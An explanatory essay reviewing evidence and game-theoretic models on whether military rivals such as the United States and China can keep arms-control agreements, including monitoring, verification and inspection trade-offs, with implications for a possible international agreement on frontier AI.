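# Do International Agreements Fail Between Military Rivals? The Evidence, and What It Means for Agreements on AI

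## What counts as rivalry and what counts as failure

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments limit what they do with AI or tell each other about it. Most proposals for an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need both the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build nearly all such models. A common objection is that military rivals do not keep agreements, so these two could never keep one. If that is right, the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is unlikely to produce limits that hold, and governments worried about AI would do better to work on domestic rules and agreements with friendly countries. But a government that wrongly accepts the objection gives up a useful tool.

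The objection is a general claim about states, so evidence on it can come from agreements on missiles, borders and sanctions as well as AI. It is also vague, because scholars disagree about which states are rivals and "do not keep" can mean several largely unrelated things.

### Two measures of rivalry

Political scientists collect data on rivalries because wars cluster among a few pairs of states. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008), a chapter by Michael Colaresi, Karen Rasler and William Thompson, reports that rivals faced each other in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, including 21 of the 23 since 1945. Researchers have defined rivalry in two main ways.

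One way to identify rivals is to count their militarized interstate disputes, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl 2006) extended the best-known list of rivalries based on these disputes through 2001. It includes pairs of states whose disputes are close together in time and form part of one long competition. Researchers choose how many disputes a pair needs to qualify. Scott Bennett required five over 25 years, with a clear issue connecting them. Cox (2010) used Bennett's list to pick the case studies in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*.

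Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas, in *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, instead define rivalry by what leaders believe. Two states are strategic rivals if each sees the other as a threatening competitor and treats it as an enemy. Researchers identify these rivalries by reading diplomatic history to see which states a government regarded as threats. According to Dreyer's *Perceptions of Rivalry*, 85.5% of the 173 pairs on Thompson's list had at least one militarized dispute and 45.7% went to war. Two states can qualify without ever having fought, and about 25 of the pairs had no militarized dispute.

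Measures of rivalry can disagree. Klein and colleagues, for example, list the United States and Haiti as rivals, but Thompson's group does not. Cox explains that, in the group's view, the United States occupied Haiti because it had other interests in Haitian politics, not because it considered Haiti a threat. Thompson's answer is surely more useful for a claim about two great powers and AI, because people who doubt that Washington and Beijing can keep an agreement are not thinking of a relationship like that one.

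Haiti is one of many such cases. Cox reports that lists of rivalries range from 34 pairs to 290, and that Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson compared six of these lists and found only 23 pairs on all of them. Any statistic about "rivals" therefore depends a good deal on which list the researcher used.

The choice of list can also bias the answer, because defining rivals by their fights removes some of the best evidence against the objection. A count of disputes leaves out pairs of states that expected to fight but did not, possibly because an agreement worked. Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues preferred Thompson's list partly for this reason in *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, a 2010 collection of security treaties from Tübingen University.

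Thompson's approach has its own difficulty, which is deciding when a rivalry ends. Cox treats the rivalry between Egypt and Israel as ended by their 1979 peace treaty. Thompson and Dreyer's 2012 list, which svmiller turned into a data file in *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, still includes the two as rivals in 2010. Depending on the classification, the treaty either ended the rivalry or was kept by two rivals for three decades. A researcher who removes pairs from the list as soon as they settle will find few rivals with lasting settlements, however long the settlements last.

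On the same list, China and the United States are rivals from 1949 to 1972 and again from 1996. An agreement the two signed in the 1980s would therefore not count as one between rivals, even though the governments were the same. The two are clearly rivals now. According to *tss_rivalries*, the documentation for a later version of Thompson's list that runs to 2020, the United States now sees China as its main rival, ahead of Russia.

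A definition close to Thompson's best fits the claim about AI: rivals are two states that each treat the other as a likely military opponent and expect further disputes. Allies are states with a formal defence commitment to each other or a long record of military cooperation. Two states can be both allies and rivals. Greece and Turkey have both belonged to NATO since 1952, and Thompson and Dreyer class them as rivals from 1955. The categories also shift with time. Vaynman points out in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on arms control, that today's allies can compete with each other now and become enemies later.

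### Four kinds of failure

Rivals can fail to sign an agreement at all. Cox describes how Israel and Syria reached a disengagement agreement, which was still in force in 2005, but never a peace treaty. If the objection is about this kind of failure, it concerns whether rivals sign agreements and has no bearing on whether they keep the ones they sign. It is also hard to test, because there is little record of why a treaty was never signed. The two governments may have feared cheating, or they may have wanted incompatible things.

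Most people who raise the objection probably have broken promises in mind. A state can break an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it kept developing biological weapons after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It can also break one openly, as Germany did in 1935 when it announced that it was rearming in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles. A secret breach is more worrying for a rival. Vaynman points out that a state that wrongly expects mutual restraint, and so fails to match a new threat, can end up worse off than if it had paid for the weapons from the start.

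An agreement that ends by withdrawal or lapse has not necessarily failed. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, after giving the notice that the treaty required. The limits had been in force for thirty years, and the two sides were clearly rivals for most of that time. Anyone who cites the withdrawal as proof that rivals do not keep agreements should say how long an agreement has to last to count as kept.

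Finally, both sides may keep an agreement that changes nothing. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bars its members from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where neither superpower had much wish to put them. Some sceptics think much of arms control is like this, with agreements reflecting what powerful states already want to do. Vaynman describes their view but neither endorses it nor tries to refute it. If they are right, even perfect compliance between rivals would not show that agreements restrain them, since the states would have behaved the same way without an agreement.

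It matters which kind of failure a piece of evidence is about. Bernauer and colleagues found 303 security treaties and international organisations that linked 125 pairs of rivals or former rivals between 1945 and 2006. This is good evidence that such states sign agreements, but of little else, because the dataset records when a pair signed and, in most cases, not when either side left. The dataset's compilers defend the omission by arguing that pairs that regularly break agreements will have few to begin with. That may be true, but it assumes an answer to part of the question at issue. Reducing one kind of failure can also increase another. Governments that fear cheating may sign only agreements that are easy to keep (a selection effect), and then there will be few broken agreements and many empty ones.

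### Monitoring and verification

Whether a secret breach is discovered depends on two activities that are easy to confuse. Monitoring is collecting information on what the other party does, and verification is judging from that information whether the other party is keeping the agreement. States can do some monitoring without the other party's help, using satellites, sensors and intelligence, which are called national technical means. If a treaty limits missiles, for example, a satellite can photograph the silos for an analyst to count, without the other country's consent. But a satellite cannot see what is being assembled inside a factory, so inspectors have to go in, with the other government's permission. This is cooperative monitoring, which also includes data exchanges and devices that one side installs on the other's territory.

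Cooperative monitoring can settle questions that a satellite cannot, but it is more expensive and carries a security risk, since access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that would be useful in a war. Governments treat this tradeoff as a central matter. Vaynman recounts that when American officials met President Reagan in a Miami hotel in September 1987 to go through the open questions on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the question at the top of their list was how much verification to ask for.

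### What the claim can mean, and how to test it

The two governments signed that treaty three months later, with doubts on both sides about whether the other meant it. This is normal, because arms control is by definition something that potential enemies do. The most widely accepted definition, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961 and Vaynman adopts, is military cooperation between "potential enemies" meant to make war less likely, limit the damage if it comes anyway, and lower the costs of preparing for it. Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more common than wars between states.

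Vaynman's collection of 225 agreements shows that agreements of this kind exist, but it does not refute any more careful version of the objection. "Potential enemies" is a broad category, and the collection includes agreements between states with fairly good relations as well as terms that a victor imposed on a beaten enemy, as at Versailles. It also gives no success rate.

The remaining objection is that cooperation is harder to start and sustain between rivals than between allies. Even if half of all agreements between rivals broke down within ten years, we could not blame rivalry without knowing how many agreements between allies broke down over the same period. The agreements compared would also have to require similar things and allow similar checks. Comparing a missile treaty between rivals with a fishing quota between allies, for example, would not show whether rivalry made the difference.

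Bernauer and colleagues' scale, which ranks agreements by how much they demand of the states that sign them, gives some idea of what "like" involves. The first three columns below follow the scale and the collection's examples, and the last shows whether the pair were rivals at the time, according to Thompson and Dreyer's list.

| Level | What the states take on | Example | Rivals at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
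| 1 | A single exchange of information | China and India, on keeping the peace along their disputed border | Yes |
| 2 | A single restraint on behaviour | India and Pakistan, on renouncing chemical weapons (1992) | Yes |
| 3 | Regular exchanges of information | United States and Soviet Union, on preventing incidents at sea (1972) | Yes |
| 4 | Lasting restraints with verification | Argentina and Brazil, on the peaceful use of nuclear energy (1991) | No, not since 1985 |
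| 5 | Joint defence or foreign policy | United States and West Germany, on air defence (1989) | No, not since 1945 |

In these examples, the demanding agreements all come after the rivalry has ended. This pattern is weak evidence, because the compilers chose the five cases to illustrate a scale rather than as a sample. The INF Treaty is a clear exception. It let inspectors into missile sites on both sides, and Thompson and Dreyer date the end of the American–Soviet rivalry to 1989, two years after the signing. Still, the table shows how comparing rivals with allies could mislead. If rivals mostly sign less demanding agreements and allies more demanding ones, a difference in how long the agreements last might be due to what they require rather than to the rivalry.

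The allied equivalent of an arms treaty may also be unwritten, in which case a count of written agreements would miss it. Vaynman argues that states that already expect restraint from each other often practice it informally, with no treaty or monitoring, because monitoring is expensive and they see little need for it.

No body of evidence allows a full comparison between rivals and non-rivals. Statistics on economic sanctions come fairly close, because governments make the same kind of demand on allies and adversaries. Experiments can keep the bargain the same and change only the partner, but the participants are seldom national leaders. Treaty records and case histories cover real security agreements, but seldom include two that are similar except for whether the parties are rivals. Technical studies of verification examine what an inspector could detect, regardless of who the other party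 is.

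## Theory of how rivals can keep a bargain without trust

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a treaty, a situation that scholars of international relations call anarchy. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, Kenneth Oye, Robert Keohane and other political scientists argued that a state will keep a bargain even with an enemy it does not trust if it expects to lose more from the enemy's response than it would gain by cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower had a reason to leave the other's satellites alone if it expected to lose its own in return.

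### The threat that sustains an agreement

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state scores more by cheating, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So if they face this choice only once, both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the agreement.

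Repeated play can change this. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then never cooperates again, a strategy called grim trigger. A state that cheats gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a point in the next round is worth today. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and the relationship might end. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1−δ) today, so cheating leaves the state no better off if δ is at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the points a state gets when it alone cheats and when both cheat, here (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

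Axelrod called the importance of later rounds the "shadow of the future". Keohane added that international institutions can make later rounds matter more by having governments meet regularly, and can also help them find out who is cheating.

A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible, but does not guarantee it. Two states that both expect cheating will both cheat, however patient they are. Cooperation can also unravel if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both will cheat in it, and neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before. Fearon considers this a minor problem in practice, since a little uncertainty about the end date can prevent it.

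### Adding rivalry and slow detection

So far each state cares only about its own points. A rival also wants the other side to have fewer points, since the other side may use its gains to build weapons. One simple way to represent this is to subtract a fraction k of the other side's points from a state's own. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured k for a real pair of states.

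With this change, keeping the agreement is worth 3−3k to each side and mutual cheating is worth 1−k. Successful cheating is still worth 5, because the victim gets nothing. The threshold becomes (2+3k)/(4+k).

Detection also takes time. If cheating goes unseen for n rounds, the cheater collects 5 points in each of them before the punishment starts, and the agreement holds only if δⁿ is at least the threshold. The last column of the table shows the longest delay at which the agreement still holds when δ is 0.9.

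| Weight on the other side's payoff (k) | Lowest δ at which the agreement can hold | Longest delay in detection, if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (each side slightly values the other's gains) | 0.37 | 9 rounds |
| 0 (each side is indifferent to the other's gains) | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 2 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | Fails even at one round |
| 1 | 1.00 | Never holds |

When k is 1, no threat can sustain an agreement, because each side's gain is cancelled by the other's equal gain and keeping the agreement is worth nothing to either. At any lower k an agreement remains possible, but the states have to be more patient or detect cheating faster. If a round is a year, the pair with k at 0.9 can keep an agreement as long as each side detects cheating within about four months. Rivals therefore need better monitoring than friends do for the same agreement, even though inspections carry a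 security risk.

Fearon derives a condition of the same form, with a detection lag in place of n. It also implies that an agreement is easier to enforce when the alternative is bad for both sides, and that one between equally powerful states is easier to enforce when it divides the benefits evenly, because a state that gets a bad deal has less to lose by breaking it.

### Fear of the other side's gains

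The weight k is a crude version of an argument that realists made against Axelrod and Keohane. Realists hold that anarchy forces states to worry about their survival. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that the newer theorists had misunderstood how anarchy inhibits cooperation. In his view, a state worries about relative gains as well as cheating, so it may turn down an agreement that benefits it because its partner would gain more and could later become a stronger enemy.

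Suppose an agreement would give one state 2 extra points and the other 4. The first state is better off only if 2 is more than 4k, so it refuses once k passes 0.5, even if it is certain that the other side will comply. If the two could split the same gains 3 and 3, both would accept at any k below 1. Fearon similarly argues that relative gains block an agreement only if the states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power between them, and that realists had not explained when this would be so. Money is easy to divide, but the benefits of limiting a weapon are harder to divide when one side leads, because the side that is behind may insist on catching up first.

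Duncan Snidal replied to the realists in 1991 that the fear of a rival gaining more weakens as the number of states grows. If there are many competitors, two states that cooperate both pull ahead of the rest, and a state that refuses a slightly uneven deal with one competitor may fall behind all the others. But Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two states. His argument therefore doesn't help much with an agreement that depends mainly on Washington and Beijing, unless each also worries about falling behind a third country.

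*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) offers a more useful reply for this case. Earlier writers had assumed that some states simply care about relative gains, but Powell traces the concern to the constraints states face. A state in Powell's model wants only to do well itself. If war would do an attacker little damage, though, a state's partner can use a larger gain now to attack it later, and the relative loss becomes an absolute one. If war would be destructive enough to rule out an attack, the partner's larger gain does little harm and the two can cooperate. On this account, k depends on how destructive war would be and is not a fixed feature of a rivalry. Nuclear weapons should lower k, at least for gains that matter only in an all-out war.

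The early evidence for relative gains was also weaker than the theory. Grieco's main case was negotiations between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers. Fearon found little sign that either side feared military threats or economic extortion, and interpreted the dispute as ordinary hard bargaining. The two sides were also allies, so their negotiations could not have shown much about how rivals behave.

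Hard bargaining is common because any division of a fixed good leaves one side with less. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (svmiller 2024) applies this to the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, so India accepted a relative loss to a rival. The agreement shows that a relative loss need not prevent a state from signing, though one case does not refute Grieco.

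A more serious worry is that the repeated game assumes a victim of cheating can still retaliate afterwards. Fearon points out that if today's gains shift bargaining power, the threat of retaliation may be empty by the time a state needs it. Tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, then fails however patient the two sides are. The same would happen if a state expected undetected work on frontier AI to give it a lead that its rival could never close. So the case for an agreement depends a good deal on whether such a lead is possible, and on whether the other side would notice the cheating in time.

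### Telling defence from attack

Two states that want only to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. One buys missiles to deter an attack, and the other, which cannot be sure that is their purpose, buys its own. Both are then less safe. This is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when it is mild enough for states to cooperate.

Part of Jervis's answer draws on the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is more likely when states gain less from exploiting the other side, lose less from being exploited, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose more from mutual conflict, and expect each other to cooperate. In the example above, cutting the reward for successful cheating from 5 points to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 for indifferent states, and from 0.78 to 0.71 when k is 0.5.

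The other part concerns weapons and geography. Jervis asked whether defence is easier than attack, and whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. The answers give four possible worlds. States are safest when defence is easier and they can see who is preparing only to defend. They are in most danger when attack is easier and all preparations look alike. If defence is easier but offensive and defensive weapons look alike, states may arm against each other needlessly, but an attack is less likely to succeed. If attack is easier but the two kinds of weapons look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying offensive weapons, and states get some warning when a neighbour does buy them.

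This suggests that rivals should try to limit weapons that are mainly useful for attack and leave defensive ones alone, but it can be hard to decide which are which. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes critics who doubt that anyone can sort weapons this way, or that governments pay attention to the difference when they make policy. Nuclear strategists have even classed missile defence as offensive, because a country protected by it might strike first without fearing retaliation, though a rival that buys it may sincerely think of it as defensive. Jervis's distinction is helpful where it can be drawn, but two governments may need to agree on which weapons are offensive before they can agree on limits.

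Arms races can also persist when each side knows the other's intentions. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), a state that arms to deter an attack finds peace less attractive because it has to keep paying for the weapons. That makes it more willing to attack, so the other side has to arm more as well. The two can agree to limit their forces, but not to levels so low that one of them would rather fight. If this is right, modest limits may be the most that rivals can sustain, but an agreement on such limits could last for decades and would still restrain their arming.

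### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Fearon's 1998 article explains why rivals who expect to face each other for generations can struggle to reach an agreement, even if their patience would make it easier to keep. Before two states can keep an agreement, they have to settle its terms, and they usually prefer different ones. The longer they expect the terms to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones.

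In Fearon's model there are two possible agreements, one favoured by each state. State 1 gets x per year under the agreement it prefers and y under the other, while state 2 gets 1−x and 1−y. Until one of them gives in, they pay costs of c₁ and c₂ per year. If they do not settle immediately, the expected wait is

(x−y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x−y)])

where r is the annual discount rate, which is low when states care a lot about the future. As r approaches zero the wait grows without limit. A patient state sees a larger lifetime prize in the better terms, and also minds less about getting an agreement next year instead of this year.

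Fearon works through a case in which x is 1, y is 0 and each side's cost is 5. At a discount rate of 10% the states settle within a year about 63% of the time in the slowest equilibrium, and the expected wait is one year. At 5% it would be two years. Rivalry makes the wait longer still. If each state again subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, better terms matter more and a shared loss matters less, and the expected wait at 10% rises from one year to three years and nine months. (This last figure extends the invented illustration above and is not Fearon's.)

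The model may exaggerate the delay because it allows only two agreements, whereas real negotiators can offer compromises. In most bargaining models that allow compromises, the two sides settle at once if each knows how much the other would suffer without an agreement. When this information is private, some models still produce long delays, because a side can hold out to show that it can bear having no agreement. Fearon acknowledges this limitation and claims only that a long future will sometimes cause a harmful standoff.

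Fearon's example is the American–Soviet arms race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that no disarmament agreement could be enforced without them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that monitoring was not the main obstacle, because most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. Fearon accepts much of this but interprets the evidence differently. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Dulles thought the race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire of it first, so the United States appears to have been waiting for better terms.

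One memo cannot prove what a whole administration wanted, but Fearon's reading affects how to interpret both other failures to sign and successes. In case studies of negotiations, governments mostly argue over terms and show few signs of fearing cheating. Fearon warns that this may be a selection effect, since governments that expect cheating may never start serious talks.

### If rivals want incompatible things

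All these arguments assume that an agreement would leave both sides better off. Sceptics can reject that assumption, as *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) does most directly. Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while China and Russia want to replace it. On this view, China and Russia are building up their militaries to do so, and will not accept any limit that matters. Trachtenberg also cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is least needed. The United States, for example, could easily sign an arms treaty with Britain or France, but has no reason to.

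If this is correct, better inspections and a longer future would not produce an agreement, because both sides prefer no agreement to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock. Oye advised scholars who see states in conflict to consider Deadlock first, before asking why the states missed a shared gain. In the example above, Deadlock occurs when k rises above 1.

But opposed aims alone do not produce Deadlock. Two governments can disagree completely about who should lead the world and still both prefer to avoid an accidental war, or to save money on weapons that the other side will match. Even a state that wants dominance gains nothing from a race that ends in a draw. Trachtenberg's conclusion follows only if at least one side expects to win the race, or thinks the chance of winning is worth the expense and risk. That may be true of China and nuclear weapons today, but showing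 it requires evidence about nuclear weapons specifically, beyond a general statement of Chinese ambitions.

Gray's remark is partly right. The threshold rises with rivalry, so the pairs of states with the most to fear from each other find agreements hardest to keep. However, they also tend to lose the most without an agreement, and under Fearon's condition, larger losses make an agreement easier to enforce. Friendly states such as Britain and the United States have no arms race to end. An arms treaty is most useful to states that are hostile enough to be racing but not so hostile that each counts any gain by the other as an equal loss to itself.

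Trachtenberg's historical evidence is also inconclusive. American officials hoped that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but Trachtenberg notes that the biggest build-up came after the treaty was signed. He concludes that Moscow wanted an advantage and did not share the American idea of stability. Maurer's account of the same treaty suggests that such different aims need not prevent an agreement. Governments sign arms treaties to disarm, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage, and the Nixon administration combined these aims. Two sides can sign for different reasons as long as each prefers the treaty to having no treaty.

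Trachtenberg also points to repeated Soviet and Russian cheating. That is a strong reason to demand verification but not good evidence of Deadlock, because in the prisoner's dilemma, too, each side would most like to cheat while the other complies. A state that cheats in secret may still value the agreement, and may stop if it expects the other side to find out.

A refusal to negotiate is just as hard to interpret. China might be building up its nuclear forces because no limit would ever suit it, or because it expects better terms once it has caught up. Dulles's memo shows that an American government once reasoned in the second way. The two motives look the same from outside for years, but continuing to make offers is worthwhile only if the second is the real one. Trachtenberg favours regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, so his argument is against negotiated limits, not every kind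 of contact.

The theory gives the conditions under which rivals will keep a bargain, but not how often real rivals meet them. Nobody can observe k directly. Fearon found even discount rates difficult to compare across cases, because elections, unstable governments and changes in what an agreement is worth all affect them. Analysts can also too easily explain any result afterwards, by saying that the rivalry was too intense or detection too slow if an agreement collapsed, and that neither was true if it survived.

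## Theory of why inspections are harder between rivals

In Fearon's condition, the delay in detecting cheating is fixed, but governments can shorten it by admitting each other's inspectors. Rivals often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons is the risk that inspections will reveal military secrets. If this is right, two rivals can fail to agree even when both would have complied, because inspections would be too dangerous.

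### Who arms and who monitors

In the model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. The two have a dispute, and in each period A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or acts against B by invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions as equivalent because each is a costly way for A to preserve its power relative to B.

If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can still spend money on arming in secret. If the attempt succeeds within the period, A finds out at once, because B wants A to know about its new strength. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A may or may not notice it, but A never gets a false alarm.

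Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates it or responds with war or an arms race. Both outcomes waste resources that the two could have divided. B also keeps inspectors out because, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix, it would gain nothing by admitting them and would do worse in a war if it did. B isn't trying to hide its arming, since A already expects it.

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. Coe and Vaynman distinguish closed deals from open ones. In a closed deal, such as the SALT I limits on American and Soviet missile launchers, B admits no inspectors and A relies on its own satellites and spies. In an open deal, such as the INF Treaty, B also accepts cooperative monitoring.

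### How much detection a deal needs

A deal saves the two sides the cost of arming and conflict. A can use part of this saving to reward B for not arming, and can withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating. With the notation slightly simplified, a closed deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

where

- δ is the discount factor, as before
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period
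- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S is the surplus, meaning how much better off the two sides are in total with the deal than without it
- G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished
- c is what it costs B to try to arm for one period.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost. The left-hand side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses its reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails but A detects it.

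As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.1, S is 1.5 and G is 3.5. If arming succeeds with probability 0.3 per period, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 3.5 − 0.1 = 0.845. The expected loss is 1.35 × (0.3 + 0.7τ), which equals the temptation when τ is about 0.47, so A needs almost an even chance of noticing each attempt. If arming is half as likely to succeed, a chance of 0.15 is enough.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Chance of detection that a deal needs (τ) |
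|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | No deal, even if detection is certain |

The minimum chance of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, depends on the weapon and on who is building it. A country with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner, because a secret programme there could succeed quickly. Limiting that country to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few extra warheads matter less when it already has a hundred. Satellites and spies can usually meet the requirement for warships, which are large and look nothing like merchant vessels, but are much less likely to meet it for cyber weapons.

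### When openness becomes unsafe

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in, which makes A more likely to detect a violation. But whatever else the inspectors learn improves A's prospects in a war. At some level of openness, A would rather use this advantage than keep the deal. The security requirement is that B's openness stay below this level, which is called the ceiling.

To extend the example, suppose that the whole dispute is worth 10 and that a war now would leave A with 7.5 and B with 1, leaving the same surplus of 1.5. Satellites alone give A a 0.2 chance of detecting an attempt to arm, and arming succeeds with probability 0.3, so a closed deal is impossible. Suppose also that each extra 0.1 of detection from inspectors shifts 0.1 of the value of a war from B to A. An open deal then works if the chance of detection is between about 0.57 and 0.76. The minimum is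 higher than 0.47 because A's better prospects in a war lead it to demand more to stay at peace, so it has less left to reward B with.

If each extra 0.1 of detection instead shifts 0.25, the ceiling falls to about 0.42. Above it, A would need so much to stay at peace that B would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. But A needs a detection chance of at least 0.47 to deter secret cheating. Any inspections strong enough to reassure A would therefore endanger B, so there is no deal, even though both states would prefer one to war.

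How much inspection a government can accept depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on making it into bombs. Production is slow and takes place at a few large plants, while weapons work is quick and small enough that a government can do it on almost any military base and pass it off as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors checking the second ban would therefore have to visit many more sites that the government keeps secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comprehensively monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics considered this a loophole, but a deal that included the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign, since the United States could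 have used what inspectors saw there to choose targets.

Secretive governments also have more to lose from inspections. A foreign inspector learns little that is not already public in a country with a free press where civilian firms own the relevant sites. But if the army owns the sites and also protects the regime from its own population, an inspection could reveal corruption, disloyal officers or the poor state of other weapons.

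In the main model only B can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm and monitor. In that case, a trade-off that is too severe for either government prevents a deal, even if the other is comfortable with inspectors.

### What would happen without the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that a deal is always possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing except whether B is arming. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. Without a deal, that is what would happen. With a deal and perfect monitoring, the worst that could happen is the same, so A risks nothing by signing, and both avoid the expense of arming if B complies.

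If this is right, hostility and temptation do not by themselves rule out an agreement. Sceptics who say rivals cannot keep agreements because they don't trust each other would have to explain why better monitoring could not replace trust.

The result relies on several assumptions, however. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short, so B cannot get far before A reacts. In the last row of the table, which drops this assumption, arming has a 0.5 chance of success in a single period. Even certain detection is then not enough, because B is too likely to finish before A can act.

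They also assume that conflict wastes something both sides value, which excludes Deadlock, where one side prefers the race to any limit. In their model, A makes offers that B accepts or rejects, so the two never spend years holding out for better terms, as rivals do in Fearon's model. The result therefore shows only that fear of cheating need not prevent a deal if the inspected state can prove its compliance safely and quickly enough.

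### Why allies have less to fear from inspectors

The model is about adversaries, but it suggests why the trade-off is usually mild between allies. Openness is dangerous because the monitor could use what it learns to gain more by fighting. An ally that learns where another's air defences are weak gains little, because it does not expect to attack them and may already know, since allied forces train together and share bases. In the example, each step towards openness would shift almost nothing from B to A, and the ceiling would be far above the minimum. The minimum would probably be lower too, because an ally gains less by secretly arming against its partner.

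This supports a limited version of the claim that rivals find agreements harder. For the same weapon and the same inspections, allies may be able to reach a deal that rivals cannot. The size of the difference depends on the weapon. Where satellites are good enough and a closed deal is possible, the trade-off does not arise, so rivals do not have this disadvantage.

Rivals can also reduce the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying, and better sensors for watching from outside. Negotiators can limit what inspectors see, as they did for the INF Treaty with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

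### Ships, armies and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the arms talks between the two world wars. The great powers limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none.

Large warships were easy to monitor from outside because they took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and newspapers could report on them. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring their guns, because neither was in real doubt. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but would notice a large one. The naval treaties included no inspections, but they held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when Japan and Germany abandoned the limits.

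Armies and air forces were harder to count. Countries with conscription had many trained men in civilian jobs whom they could recall quickly. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they could not clearly separate the military industry from the civilian one. A deal without inspectors was therefore impossible. Inspectors might have solved the problem. The Allies were already using them in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials thought they worked. But Germany had been defeated, so the Allies did not need to make the inspections safe for it.

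The victors were much less willing to accept inspectors themselves. American officials feared that Japan would learn how weakly the Philippines were defended. Britain had let some of its stocks of war material run dangerously low. The Admiralty thought this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know, and its First Lord worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

Britain was worried partly about what inspections would reveal to France, a friendly country. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French that it had little to defend them with. The French would not have used this information to attack, but they might have stopped relying on Britain's guarantee. The trade-off can therefore affect friendly states too, when one of them is bluffing about its strength.

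Another explanation, based on Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, is that the powers limited battleships because they considered them offensive. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts and British and American records they read. Governments tried to identify offensive weapons, but each argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

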